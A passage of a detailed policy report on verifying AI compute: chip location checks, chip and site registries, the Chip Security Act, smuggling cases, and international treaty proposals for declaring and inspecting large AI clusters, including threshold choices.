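A location check tests whether a chip is where the registry lists it, without anyone visiting. The usual proposal relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip proves its identity by signing its reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Light in a fiber-optic cable covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 300 kilometers away, because the signal had to go there and back. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

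The owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. But a 3-millisecond reply can't show whether a chip is in Singapore or just across the border in Malaysia. This check is useful for export controls, where the country matters most, but it can't confirm an address on a site register.

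The method fails if someone extracts the private key, because an ordinary computer in Singapore could then respond in place of a chip in China. Scher and Thiergart think that existing chips probably couldn't withstand such an attack by the most capable governments, and that more secure ones would take at least two years to develop. A faster option is to seal each existing chip in a tamper-proof box with a small secure processor, though someone would first have to find the chips. The check also needs an internet connection. A chip that doesn't respond may be stolen, broken or switched off, so officials would need to inspect some of the chips that don't respond.

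Nvidia already offers a less demanding version. Its free Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, lets customers monitor their GPUs and verify their identity and location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software infers location from data that servers send about themselves and from communication delays. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the software.

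Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 GPUs, not many more than Larkfield would hold. The new requirement will increase that number, but it doesn't apply to American neoclouds or to buyers that aren't cloud companies. Nvidia set the requirement as a condition of sale and could drop it, and presents it as a way for customers to prepare for BIS audits. A government registry would need the same data from every owner, including those who would rather not provide it.

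### The Chip Security Act

A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of verification for exported chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026, but it is not yet law. In November, it was one of three chip security bills lawmakers were considering for the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott for the first time backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China that committee members want in the defense bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Congress was expected to release the defense bill's final text later that month.

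The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to show whether a chip had gone illegally to a "destination of concern." The department could choose location signals, but it could also accept on-site audits, so the mechanism need not be inside the chip. The requirement would not cover chips that stay in the United States, so the bill would not create a complete chip registry.

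In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random or short-notice ones. An operator that knows the date can move chips in or out before the auditors arrive. The department could fix this in its rules, since "periodic" audits can still be unannounced.

The industry's main objection is technical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it. They put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America, and Nvidia didn't respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked for confirmation. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes the association's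 claim harder to defend for ordinary customers, though it doesn't prove that the software would withstand an intelligence agency.

### Smuggling and the quality of sales records

At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed, "regretfully," that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had publicly acknowledged that smugglers had taken the company's chips into China, after long denying it. He said Nvidia followed export rules but couldn't control how its chips moved through the supply chain.

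Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that the US government is investigating for possible smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang said he learned of the investigation in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after visits to Megaspeed's data centers raised concerns. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes Huang as saying that Megaspeed seemed not to want Nvidia "to look at some of the boxes." Huang also said Nvidia was learning from news reports about companies that may have worked with Megaspeed.

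Nvidia must know how many chips it sells and to whom, because it bills the buyers. Huang's testimony suggests that it knows much less about the chips after the first sale, when server makers, data centers and cloud companies all handle them. Post-sale visits help only if the customer cooperates. With a chip registry, inspectors could at least have asked Megaspeed to produce the chips with particular serial numbers, and a refusal would have been a violation in itself.

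In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report. The charges are still allegations. That sum would buy around 80,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, close to the 100,000 that a frontier training run used not long ago. Prosecutions can't show the total amount of smuggling because they include only the people investigators caught.

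### Finding the missing chips

With both registers, officials could work out how many chips a country can't account for. The table shows the calculation for a hypothetical country that has bought a million AI chips since its registry began.

| Where the chips are | Number |
|---|---|
| Sold into the country | 1,000,000 |
| Declared at registered sites | 860,000 |
| In stock with distributors or held as spares | 70,000 |
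| Scrapped | 40,000 |
| **Gap to explain** | **30,000** |

A gap can have lawful explanations. Of the 30,000 chips in the gap, perhaps 14,000 are at universities and companies too small to have to register, and another 6,000 were in transit on the day of the count, which leaves 10,000 unexplained.

If the sales figure were off by 2 percent, or 20,000 chips, officials couldn't tell whether the 10,000 missing chips had been smuggled or were a bookkeeping error. If the chips were like Larkfield's, each with about twice the computing power of an H100, 20,000 of them would match about 42,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 70 days. A 2 percent error, which would be acceptable in most government statistics, could therefore hide a cluster capable of a training run that would have been reportable under the US rule proposed in 2024.

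The problem grows with the country's stock of chips. With five million chips, a 2 percent error would be 100,000 chips, more than Larkfield holds. To detect a missing cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the upper limit in *A Narrow Path*, officials in the smaller country would need an error below about half a percent. The count would also have to become more accurate over time, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that this requirement falls about threefold a year.

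Serial numbers make the task much easier than it looks from these percentages. Nuclear inspectors often have to measure powders and liquids, but chips come in whole units. Officials could match the two lists, rather than subtract totals, to find the serial number of each of the 30,000 missing chips and the last company to hold it. If 9,000 had last been with the same distributor, officials could investigate it first. A smuggler would have to falsify the entries for particular chips and couldn't rely on imprecise totals to hide the loss.

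### Comparing the two registers

A site register and a chip registry record the same equipment in very different detail.

| | Site register | Chip registry |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | A facility above the capacity threshold | One chip |
| Number of entries | Dozens to thousands, depending on the threshold; one for Larkfield | Millions; 86,400 for Larkfield |
| Updates | Every quarter or year, and after major changes | At every sale, move, repair or scrapping |
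| Who reports | The site's owner or operator | Chipmakers, server makers, distributors, operators and recyclers |
| What an error looks like | A missing site, or a capacity figure from before an upgrade | Chips listed with a former owner, at the wrong address or as scrapped |
| What it misses | Small sites working together, and chips that leave after the report | Tenants, older chips that nobody registered, and chips from factories outside the system |

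Inspectors could check chip records against site records because different companies supply them. If Larkfield's operator declared 86,400 chips but sellers had delivered 95,000, an inspector could ask about the other 8,600. If 20,000 chips had gone to a warehouse and stayed there for a year, the warehouse might be an undeclared data center or a stop on the way to another country. An inspector who found unregistered chips at Larkfield would have evidence of smuggling that the site's total alone wouldn't provide.

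This works less well when one company fills in both registers. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centers, so officials would need production figures from the factories as an independent check. Chips from a secret factory installed at an undeclared site would not appear in either register. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably prevent secret production for some years by tracking the specialized machines that chip factories need. That depends on whether the countries with those factories take part.

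Neither registry shows what a chip is being used for, and a chip registry also doesn't show who is renting it. When Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, the chips were where they were supposed to be. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes to address this by combining a registry and a documented chain of custody with identity checks on buyers and location checks after each sale. It takes most of its mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart, so it is more a plan for combining their ideas than independent evidence that they would work.

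Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers. A country that only wants to regulate its own companies could start more cheaply with a site register and ask the largest sites for their chips' serial numbers. A full chip registry makes more sense when smuggling is a serious risk or when a treaty has to cover governments that don't trust each other.

### Privacy and trade

A chip registry would hold commercially sensitive information, such as how fast each AI company was expanding and which small firms had bought enough chips to compete. The location check can reveal less than an inspection, since it may give only a chip's general area and nobody has to enter the building. But buyers would have to trust that the mechanism had no hidden function, such as a way for a foreign government to spy on them or interfere with the chip.

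The effect on individuals depends on which chips the registry covers. Current US export controls mostly cover data center hardware, which few people have at home. Scher and Thiergart warn that if someone found a way to train large models on many gaming GPUs at once, a treaty might have to cover consumer equipment too, which would seriously reduce privacy. They think whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice a project that big, which is a good reason not to register gaming computers in advance.

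The main burden on trade is delay. In November 2026, BIS began requiring licenses to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that resells Nvidia systems in Malaysia. Rudometkin said customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance." He also worried about "vilifying an entire region."

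But he was complaining about the licenses, and said his company would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approval. Three makers of location technology made a similar argument to Congress in June 2026, saying that better verification would speed up export approvals and lead to larger contracts. The argument is plausible, though the companies acknowledged that they stand to profit from the Chip Security Act. If BIS could check where chips were after a sale, it would have less reason to hold up every sale to a whole country. Buyers who accept tracking would benefit only if BIS relaxed its licensing rules for them. If it kept the licenses and added location checks, honest customers would have to comply with both.

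## Declaring clusters under an international agreement

A government can use site registers and chip registries to learn about the clusters in its own country, but a rival has little reason to trust the figures. If the United States and China both limited the size of training runs, each would suspect the other of secretly exceeding the limit. Supporters of an international declaration want both countries to send their registers to a shared body and let inspectors compare the entries with the actual sites.

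The argument is strongest for dangers that cross borders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of an AI system that makes it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. A country that was careful with its own systems would still be exposed to a rival's careless one, and would have weakened its own industry. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Neither country gains much by stopping alone, but each might agree to stop if it could see that the other had.

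Verifiable declarations, like location checks on chips, might also allow looser trade restrictions. Baker and colleagues suggest that if officials could verify how buyers use chips, American companies could sell more of them without undermining the security aims of export controls.

### The MIRI agreement

The most detailed proposal is a draft agreement in a November 2025 research paper by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Governments are not negotiating it. The agreement would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models.

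The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. The council would act only by consensus. A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would do the technical work, and either country could veto its decisions.

Owners would report their clusters to their own government, which would send this agency a national register within 120 days of the agreement taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how the chips are connected. A country that wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for the agency's approval.

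The November 2025 draft sets its threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, low enough to include a single rack at Larkfield, the invented 150 MW site. Under its fairly precise aggregation rule, chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same job. Measuring a link's speed is easier for an inspector than deciding whether two buildings are "otherwise connected," the phrase in the EPA reporting bill.

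A large data center could keep its location and owner as long as inspectors could monitor it. A small company might have to move its chips into a larger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The agency could order a country to reduce its number of sites if there were too many to monitor.

Monitoring would start with resident inspectors, cameras and sensors for power, heat and network traffic. The agency could also slow the connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If the agency couldn't tell what the chips were doing, they would have to be turned off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

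The training limits would end frontier development. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the ban begins. At 40 percent utilization, Larkfield's main tenant would pass that limit in less than six hours. Additional training of older models would have a lower limit, 10²³ FLOP, because many of those models are already public and nobody can recall them.

For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the agency could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

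The plan's focus on training is outdated. Scher and colleagues chose it because, as of August 2025, they thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have improved a great deal since then. If the ones already in use can do useful AI research, inspectors also have to know what people are asking them to do, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder to check than whether someone is training a new model.

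Besides covering data centers, the agreement would put chip factories under monitoring and restrict research into better algorithms, which would otherwise make smaller and smaller clusters dangerous. Members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes against a country that kept working toward superintelligence.

### How long the first count would take

An appendix to the agreement sets out a timetable for bringing clusters under monitoring, starting with the largest:

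| Deadline | Clusters under monitoring | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents | Most keep running in place, with inspectors present |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | Officials trace them through sales records and interviews with technicians |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | Owners of clusters below 1,000 move them into secured facilities |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | Officials look for the remaining small clusters |

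Starting with the largest sites makes sense because a few of them hold most of the chips. To meet the first deadline, governments would need to have been tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement began, because a country with no register could hardly send inspectors to every large site on the first day.

The timetable also conflicts with the agreement's text, which gives countries 120 days to find and declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but according to the appendix, the smallest ones are expected to take two years. A country could therefore break the agreement without hiding anything, and its rivals couldn't easily tell an honest delay from a dishonest one. Scher and colleagues mention separate deadlines for each size of cluster as an alternative. That would fix the problem, though they warn that it would also give governments more time to hide chips.

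Governments could encourage owners to come forward by buying their chips, or by offering cheap electricity to those who moved their chips into a monitored building. Owners of smuggled chips would also need some form of amnesty. The paper estimates that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If the Chinese register listed serial numbers, American officials could see which chips had arrived illegally and perhaps who had sold them, so the owners would have a good reason to leave those chips off the register.

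### Starting with an exchange of information

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all this at once. They sketch six stages as one possible path:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint statement on responsible AI. Both countries begin tracking chips and share a limited amount of the data.
2. They set up secure channels between officials and warn each other of major training runs. Once a year, they confidentially disclose their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of the data centers.
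3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect, and more countries join.
5. Researchers use the time to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world builds it, with the safeguards in place.

The second stage is closest to an ordinary register. It requires no inspectors and bans nothing, and each side could check the other's list against its own satellite images. But a government can only disclose the clusters it knows about, and the United States has no compulsory national register of large AI clusters. It would have to create one or rely on intelligence about its own companies.

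### A council of two or of fifteen

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It sets the same 16-chip threshold and deadlines but would send the declarations to a more traditional international organization, a new International Superintelligence Agency. The agency's council would have 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and would decide most questions by majority vote.

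The choice of council affects who sees the details of declared training runs. Under the MIRI agreement, the technical agency would share them with the United States and China so that each could check them independently. The 15-seat agency would keep them to itself unless it found a violation. That is better for a third country that doesn't want either power studying its work, but the two powers would have to trust the agency's staff.

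It also affects surprise inspections of suspicious sites. The 15-seat council could approve one by majority vote, and the country concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its agreement, the two-country council, acting by unanimous consent, would approve such inspections. China or the United States could then block an inspection of a site on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other side would have to rely on its own intelligence to learn more.

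### Declaring ownership and declaring use

Baker and colleagues focus more on how to check compliance with an agreement than on what it should prohibit. Their framework could support a ban or a much milder rule, such as a duty to test powerful models before releasing them widely. It covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. They leave open which organization should do the checking.

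Companies would make two kinds of declaration, one listing the large clusters they own and another describing what those clusters did, including the models, training data and code involved. At Larkfield, the cloud company that owns the chips would declare ownership, and it would need its tenants' help to declare use.

Inspectors have to check that the declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. Each check has two parts, which the table applies to Larkfield.

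| Question | How someone might cheat | How inspectors might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chips do the work declared? | The main tenant trains a model but declares that it was answering customers' questions | Rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results |
| Does the declared work follow the rules? | The tenant declares its training honestly but skips a required safety test | Run the test on the model |
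| Does the declared work account for all the declared chips? | The tenant leaves out the work of 20,000 chips | Compare the declared work with power readings |
| Has anyone left out a cluster? | The owner moves 5,000 chips to an unlisted warehouse | Look for missing chips at the declared site; talk to staff |

An ownership declaration by itself helps only with the last two questions. It gives inspectors a list of chips to account for but doesn't show what the chips were doing.

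A system of checks is about as good as its weakest part, because a government that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of detecting each of the first three kinds of cheating but only a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden cluster, the government would hide a cluster. Improving the power meters at Larkfield would then achieve little.

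For this reason, Baker and colleagues want several independent ways to answer each question. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that copy the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these fairly soon, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The technical methods need much more research, and until that is done, a capable government could probably get around them.

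### Checking a model without seeing it

A declaration of use would contain some of a company's most valuable secrets, including model weights. A rival with a copy of the weights could run the model without paying to develop it. Few companies would hand such files to an international agency, particularly one with Chinese and American staff.

Baker and colleagues' main answer is Confidential Computing, a security feature that some AI chips already have. The developer and the inspector first agree on a program to test the model. The developer then supplies the model and the inspector supplies the test questions, both encrypted. The chip decrypts them only for the agreed program, then releases a short result, such as "pass" or "fail," with a digital signature that proves which program produced it. The inspector never sees the model, and the developer can't prepare the model for the questions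 because it never sees them.

The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Those organizations all wanted it to work, but in a treaty between rivals, each side would have to assume that the other's intelligence agencies would attack the chip, and Baker and colleagues expect that current versions are hackable. China might also suspect that an American chip company had built in a way to read the data.

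The alternative is a small, separate cluster that both sides guard. The developer could send in a lot of data, but only a very small amount could come out. This requires less trust in the chip's maker, because both sides can inspect the building and its cables. However, someone would have to build these clusters, and both sides would have to agree on every piece of equipment inside them.

### A more modest agency

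In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes an International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would promote frontier AI while making it safer. Countries would first regulate their own developers. The agency would then develop common standards, monitor whether countries followed them, and help share the technology's benefits.

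The declarations would be much less detailed than MIRI's. Participating countries could begin by sharing "limited, aggregated information" about data centers and cloud computing jobs. National totals wouldn't let anyone check the entry for Larkfield, though they could reveal a sudden jump in a country's capacity. On-site inspections would come last and cover only the largest clusters. Inspectors might open only randomly chosen racks to check for tampering with the monitoring equipment.

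A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to cooperate. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Those chips go out of date within a few years, so a country couldn't simply stockpile them and leave. The treaty could start with a small group of countries, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control most of the supply chain.

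Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin without China, because of general rivalry, Chinese anger over export controls and Western fears of espionage. Leaving China out would make the plan easier to start but much less useful for building trust between the two leading powers. The plan could keep a small country from becoming a "compute haven" with lax rules, but the United States would learn little about Chinese clusters. Belfield's paper, dated September 2024, also builds on the reporting duties in President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked four months later.

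### Where diplomacy stands

No government has agreed to declare its AI data centers to another. The closest step is a September 2026 agreement between the United States and China to hold talks on AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The quoted statements don't mention data centers, chips or training runs.

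The countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders' summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Trump and Xi don't seem equally worried. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. In September, the two presidents confirmed they would meet twice more in 2026, at international summits in China and the United States.

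MIRI's sequence puts the incident channel in the second stage, along with an exchange of data center locations that the American and Chinese governments have not agreed to. The channel would work better with that exchange. If Chinese officials reported that an AI system in an American data center was attacking Chinese hospitals, American officials would need to find the building and its operator quickly.

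### Missing political will

The most obvious objection is that governments don't want this. Scher and colleagues concede this, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* doesn't assume the political will exists either. The MIRI agreement would also require the United States to give up its lead in AI, and both countries to forgo any medical or economic benefits of better models.

The usual reply is that opinion can change fast. Baker and colleagues point to the cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001. An AI-assisted terrorist attack, or a near miss, might have a similar effect. This is a reasonable argument for having a draft agreement ready, but a crisis could just as easily make the two countries blame each other. Belfield relies less on a shock and expects safety tests of new models to gradually give governments shared evidence of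 the risks.

Waiting for a crisis would also make clusters harder to account for. Chips keep spreading, and Scher and colleagues fear that governments will start building secret data centers once they recognize what AI could mean for their power. A yearly exchange of data center locations and capacities needs much less political will than a ban and would be easier to start before either side has much to hide.

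### Countries that stay out

Countries that ignore an agreement to stop could also benefit from it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledges that researchers might move to such countries, and that companies there could undercut competitors that have to pay for monitoring. A member country might also secretly send its own research abroad.

Under the proposal, members would discourage countries from staying out by refusing to sell them chips or the machines that make chips. Without new supplies, an outsider's chips would gradually wear out and become obsolete. Members could also ban imports of outsiders' AI services. Countries that joined could use the members' computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would help pay for monitoring in poorer ones.

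This should work fairly well against a country with few chips and no factories to make them. It would do little against a country that already had hundreds of thousands of chips, so the team considers it vital that such countries join. Both the United States and China would have to be members, because either could supply chips to everyone else.

Withdrawal is a harder problem. A departing country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable all its large clusters within that time. But a government leaving to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep its chips. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters to permanently disable them. Each country would then have to trust the other not to use the switch in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan. The draft omits the switches and relies on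 the threat of sanctions and force.

### Abuse of central control

The MIRI agreement would give two governments control over other countries' research. Suppose a French hospital wanted to train a medical model with 10²³ FLOP. Unless the agency had made an exception for medical work, the hospital would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, and either could refuse. Governments would also track AI researchers, and an authoritarian government could use this tracking against critics.

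Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon. For readers who doubt this, the agreement would create surveillance powers to prevent a danger that might not exist.

Some safeguards don't depend on that question. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement step and would monitor only very large clusters, which would exempt universities and most companies. The 15-seat council would give other countries a vote, but the United States and China might refuse to join a body that could outvote them on a matter they consider vital to their security.

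### Leaks

Inspectors could be spies. Under the MIRI agreement, foreign officials would work inside the data centers, read developers' code and examine their training data. The agency could also request copies of models during training, so anyone who broke into its computers might steal many companies' models at once. The training limits would reduce the value of those copies, since none of the new models would be near today's frontier.

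The draft requires supervision of the agency's staff and a record of the data they open, and it forbids inspectors from taking storage devices out of the building. Sites that matter to national security could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. These rules would make it harder to steal a whole model, but an inspector could still remember a clever training method. Confidential computing would offer better protection if it could withstand attacks by governments.

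An ownership declaration is much less useful to a competitor. A rival that learned Larkfield's address and chip count couldn't use them to copy its tenants' models. An enemy could use the address to choose targets, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Governments could therefore exchange lists of sites now and wait to declare how the sites are used until the technology for protecting that information is ready.

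## Whether a capacity threshold can pick out the right facilities

Before governments can exchange lists of clusters, they have to agree on which ones to include. Proposed thresholds vary widely. The 2023 executive order's threshold was about 6,300 times as high as the 16 H100s in MIRI's draft agreement. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four give no figures, and the other four would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A good threshold would cover nearly every site where someone could build or run a dangerous model, and few others. Whether that's possible depends on what the threshold measures, which machines it counts together, and how closely a site's danger still correlates with its size.

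### Computing speed

Peak speed is the most direct measure of what a site could train. The executive order's threshold for clusters, 10²⁰ FLOP/s, equals the peak speed of about 101,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster that size performs 10²⁶ operations, the order's threshold for a reportable training run, in 29 days. A developer willing to wait 100 days could do the same run with only about 29,000 H100s, far below the cluster threshold. The order would have covered that case because it also made developers report large runs, but a law that registered only facilities would miss it.

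The number format can change how many chips it takes to reach the threshold by a factor of two. BIS's proposed rule in the Federal Register excluded the speed a chip gains by skipping zeros and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but it didn't specify how many bits the numbers should have. At the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice its 16-bit speed, 10²⁰ FLOP/s is only about 50,500 H100s. The rule referred to a cluster's maximum speed "for AI training," and Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, so either speed was a defensible reading, and the owner of 70,000 H100s couldn't have known whether to report them.

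One solution is to multiply a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Sixteen H100s perform 15,840 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 253,440. At 8 bits the speed doubles and the multiplier halves, so the score hardly changes. MIRI's draft agreement gives this weighted figure alongside the unweighted one, and US export controls use a similar measure. A rule still has to specify which format to use for chips whose speed doesn't double when the bit length halves.

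The draft agreement's threshold has a much larger safety margin than the executive order's. Even at a generous 50 percent utilization, 16 H100s need about 15 days to reach the agreement's approval threshold of 10²² FLOP and four years to reach its ban threshold of 10²⁴. (With 8-bit numbers, those times fall to about a week and two years.) Repeating the Grok 4 training run on the same chips would take about 2,000 years. The margin makes sense only if algorithms are likely to improve greatly while the agreement is in force, as MIRI expects.

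### Chips, memory and megawatts

A chip count is a poor way to compare sites, even though inspectors can easily count chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 112,000 of the company's own chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Together they match the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. Larkfield, the invented 150 MW site, has 86,400 newer chips that match about 180,000 H100s. A threshold of 100,000 chips would cover Horinger and exempt Larkfield, which is more than twice as powerful. The problem gets worse with every new generation of chips.

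A cluster's memory limits the size of the model it can hold. At 8-bit precision each weight takes one byte, so the weights of a trillion-weight model alone fill 1,000 gigabytes (GB), and training the model takes several times more memory. In April 2026, MIRI added a memory limit to its draft agreement, which now covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-speed chip memory, even if its computing power is below that of 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that without a memory limit, many small groups of chips, each below the computing limit, could train a model together. The supporting evidence is a simulation that extrapolates from smaller published experiments, so the right limit is still uncertain.

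The two limits allow the same number of H100s, since 16 of them have exactly 1,280 GB of memory. The H200, a later Nvidia chip, is no faster but has 141 GB of memory. Ten H200s would exceed the memory limit, while the computing limit alone would allow 16. As manufacturers put more memory on each chip, the memory limit will allow fewer chips in an unregistered cluster. Developers are also learning to fit capable models into less memory, which lowers the appropriate limit.

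Most of the bills in Congress use megawatts, which have an advantage because utilities already meter them. To convert megawatts into chips, Koopmanschap and Barten use a round 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Scher and Thiergart's figure of 6 MW for 5,000 H100s works out to roughly 830 per megawatt. Actual sites vary much more than these two estimates do. The table uses Scher and Thiergart's figure for H100s and Epoch AI's estimates for the three real sites.

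| Hardware | H100-equivalents per MW | What 50 MW can run | Power needed for 10²⁰ FLOP/s (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips at Horinger | 480 | 24,000 | 212 MW |
| Amazon chips at New Carlisle | 790 | 39,000 | 128 MW |
| H100s | 830 | 42,000 | 121 MW |
| Newer Nvidia chips at Colossus 2 | 1,180 | 59,000 | 85 MW |

If a treaty between the United States and China set its threshold at 50 MW, a Chinese site with Huawei's chips would reach it at about 24,000 H100-equivalents, and an American site at between 39,000 and 59,000, depending on its chips. China would probably object to this. The United States might object just as strongly to a threshold based on computing power, which would exempt a 170 MW site like Horinger.

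Whether a threshold counts IT power or total power matters less but can still decide a borderline case. The bill on reports to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets its 50 MW threshold by rated capacity or total peak load. Epoch AI assumes that a site's peak load is 1.2 times its IT power if a company like Google or Amazon runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. If regulators use total peak load, the bill's threshold is about 36 to 42 MW of IT power, enough for 42,000 to 49,000 H100-equivalents at the density of Colossus 2.

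A fixed megawatt threshold also exempts more computing power each year as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computation per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a cluster that needs 101 MW to reach 10²⁰ FLOP/s today would need less than 50 MW in about 18 months. In three years, a 50 MW threshold would exempt sites with around 200,000 H100-equivalents, about four times as many as today. This would weaken a law about dangerous models without any vote in Congress, but not a law about electricity, since the grid has to supply the same 50 MW whatever the chips can do with it.

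### Which machines count together

The executive order counted machines as one cluster if they were in a single data center and connected by links faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). The connections could be indirect, so if one machine was linked to a second and the second to a third, all three counted as one cluster. BIS's proposed rule dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center but raised the speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s.

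Under MIRI's broader definition, chips count as one cluster if they share a location, have links that total more than 25 Gbit/s, or are "networked to perform workloads together." MIRI chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the connections between AI machines but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center, so an ordinary person is unlikely to exceed it by accident.

Larkfield shows how much these definitions differ. If its two buildings each held 90,000 H100-equivalents, just below the executive order's threshold of 101,000, officials would have to decide whether they were one large cluster or two smaller ones that nobody had to report.

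| Arrangement | Executive order | Proposed rule | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estate, 400 Gbit/s links | One cluster | One cluster | One cluster |
| Same estate, 200 Gbit/s links | One cluster | Two | One cluster |
| Same estate, no links | Two | Two | One cluster |
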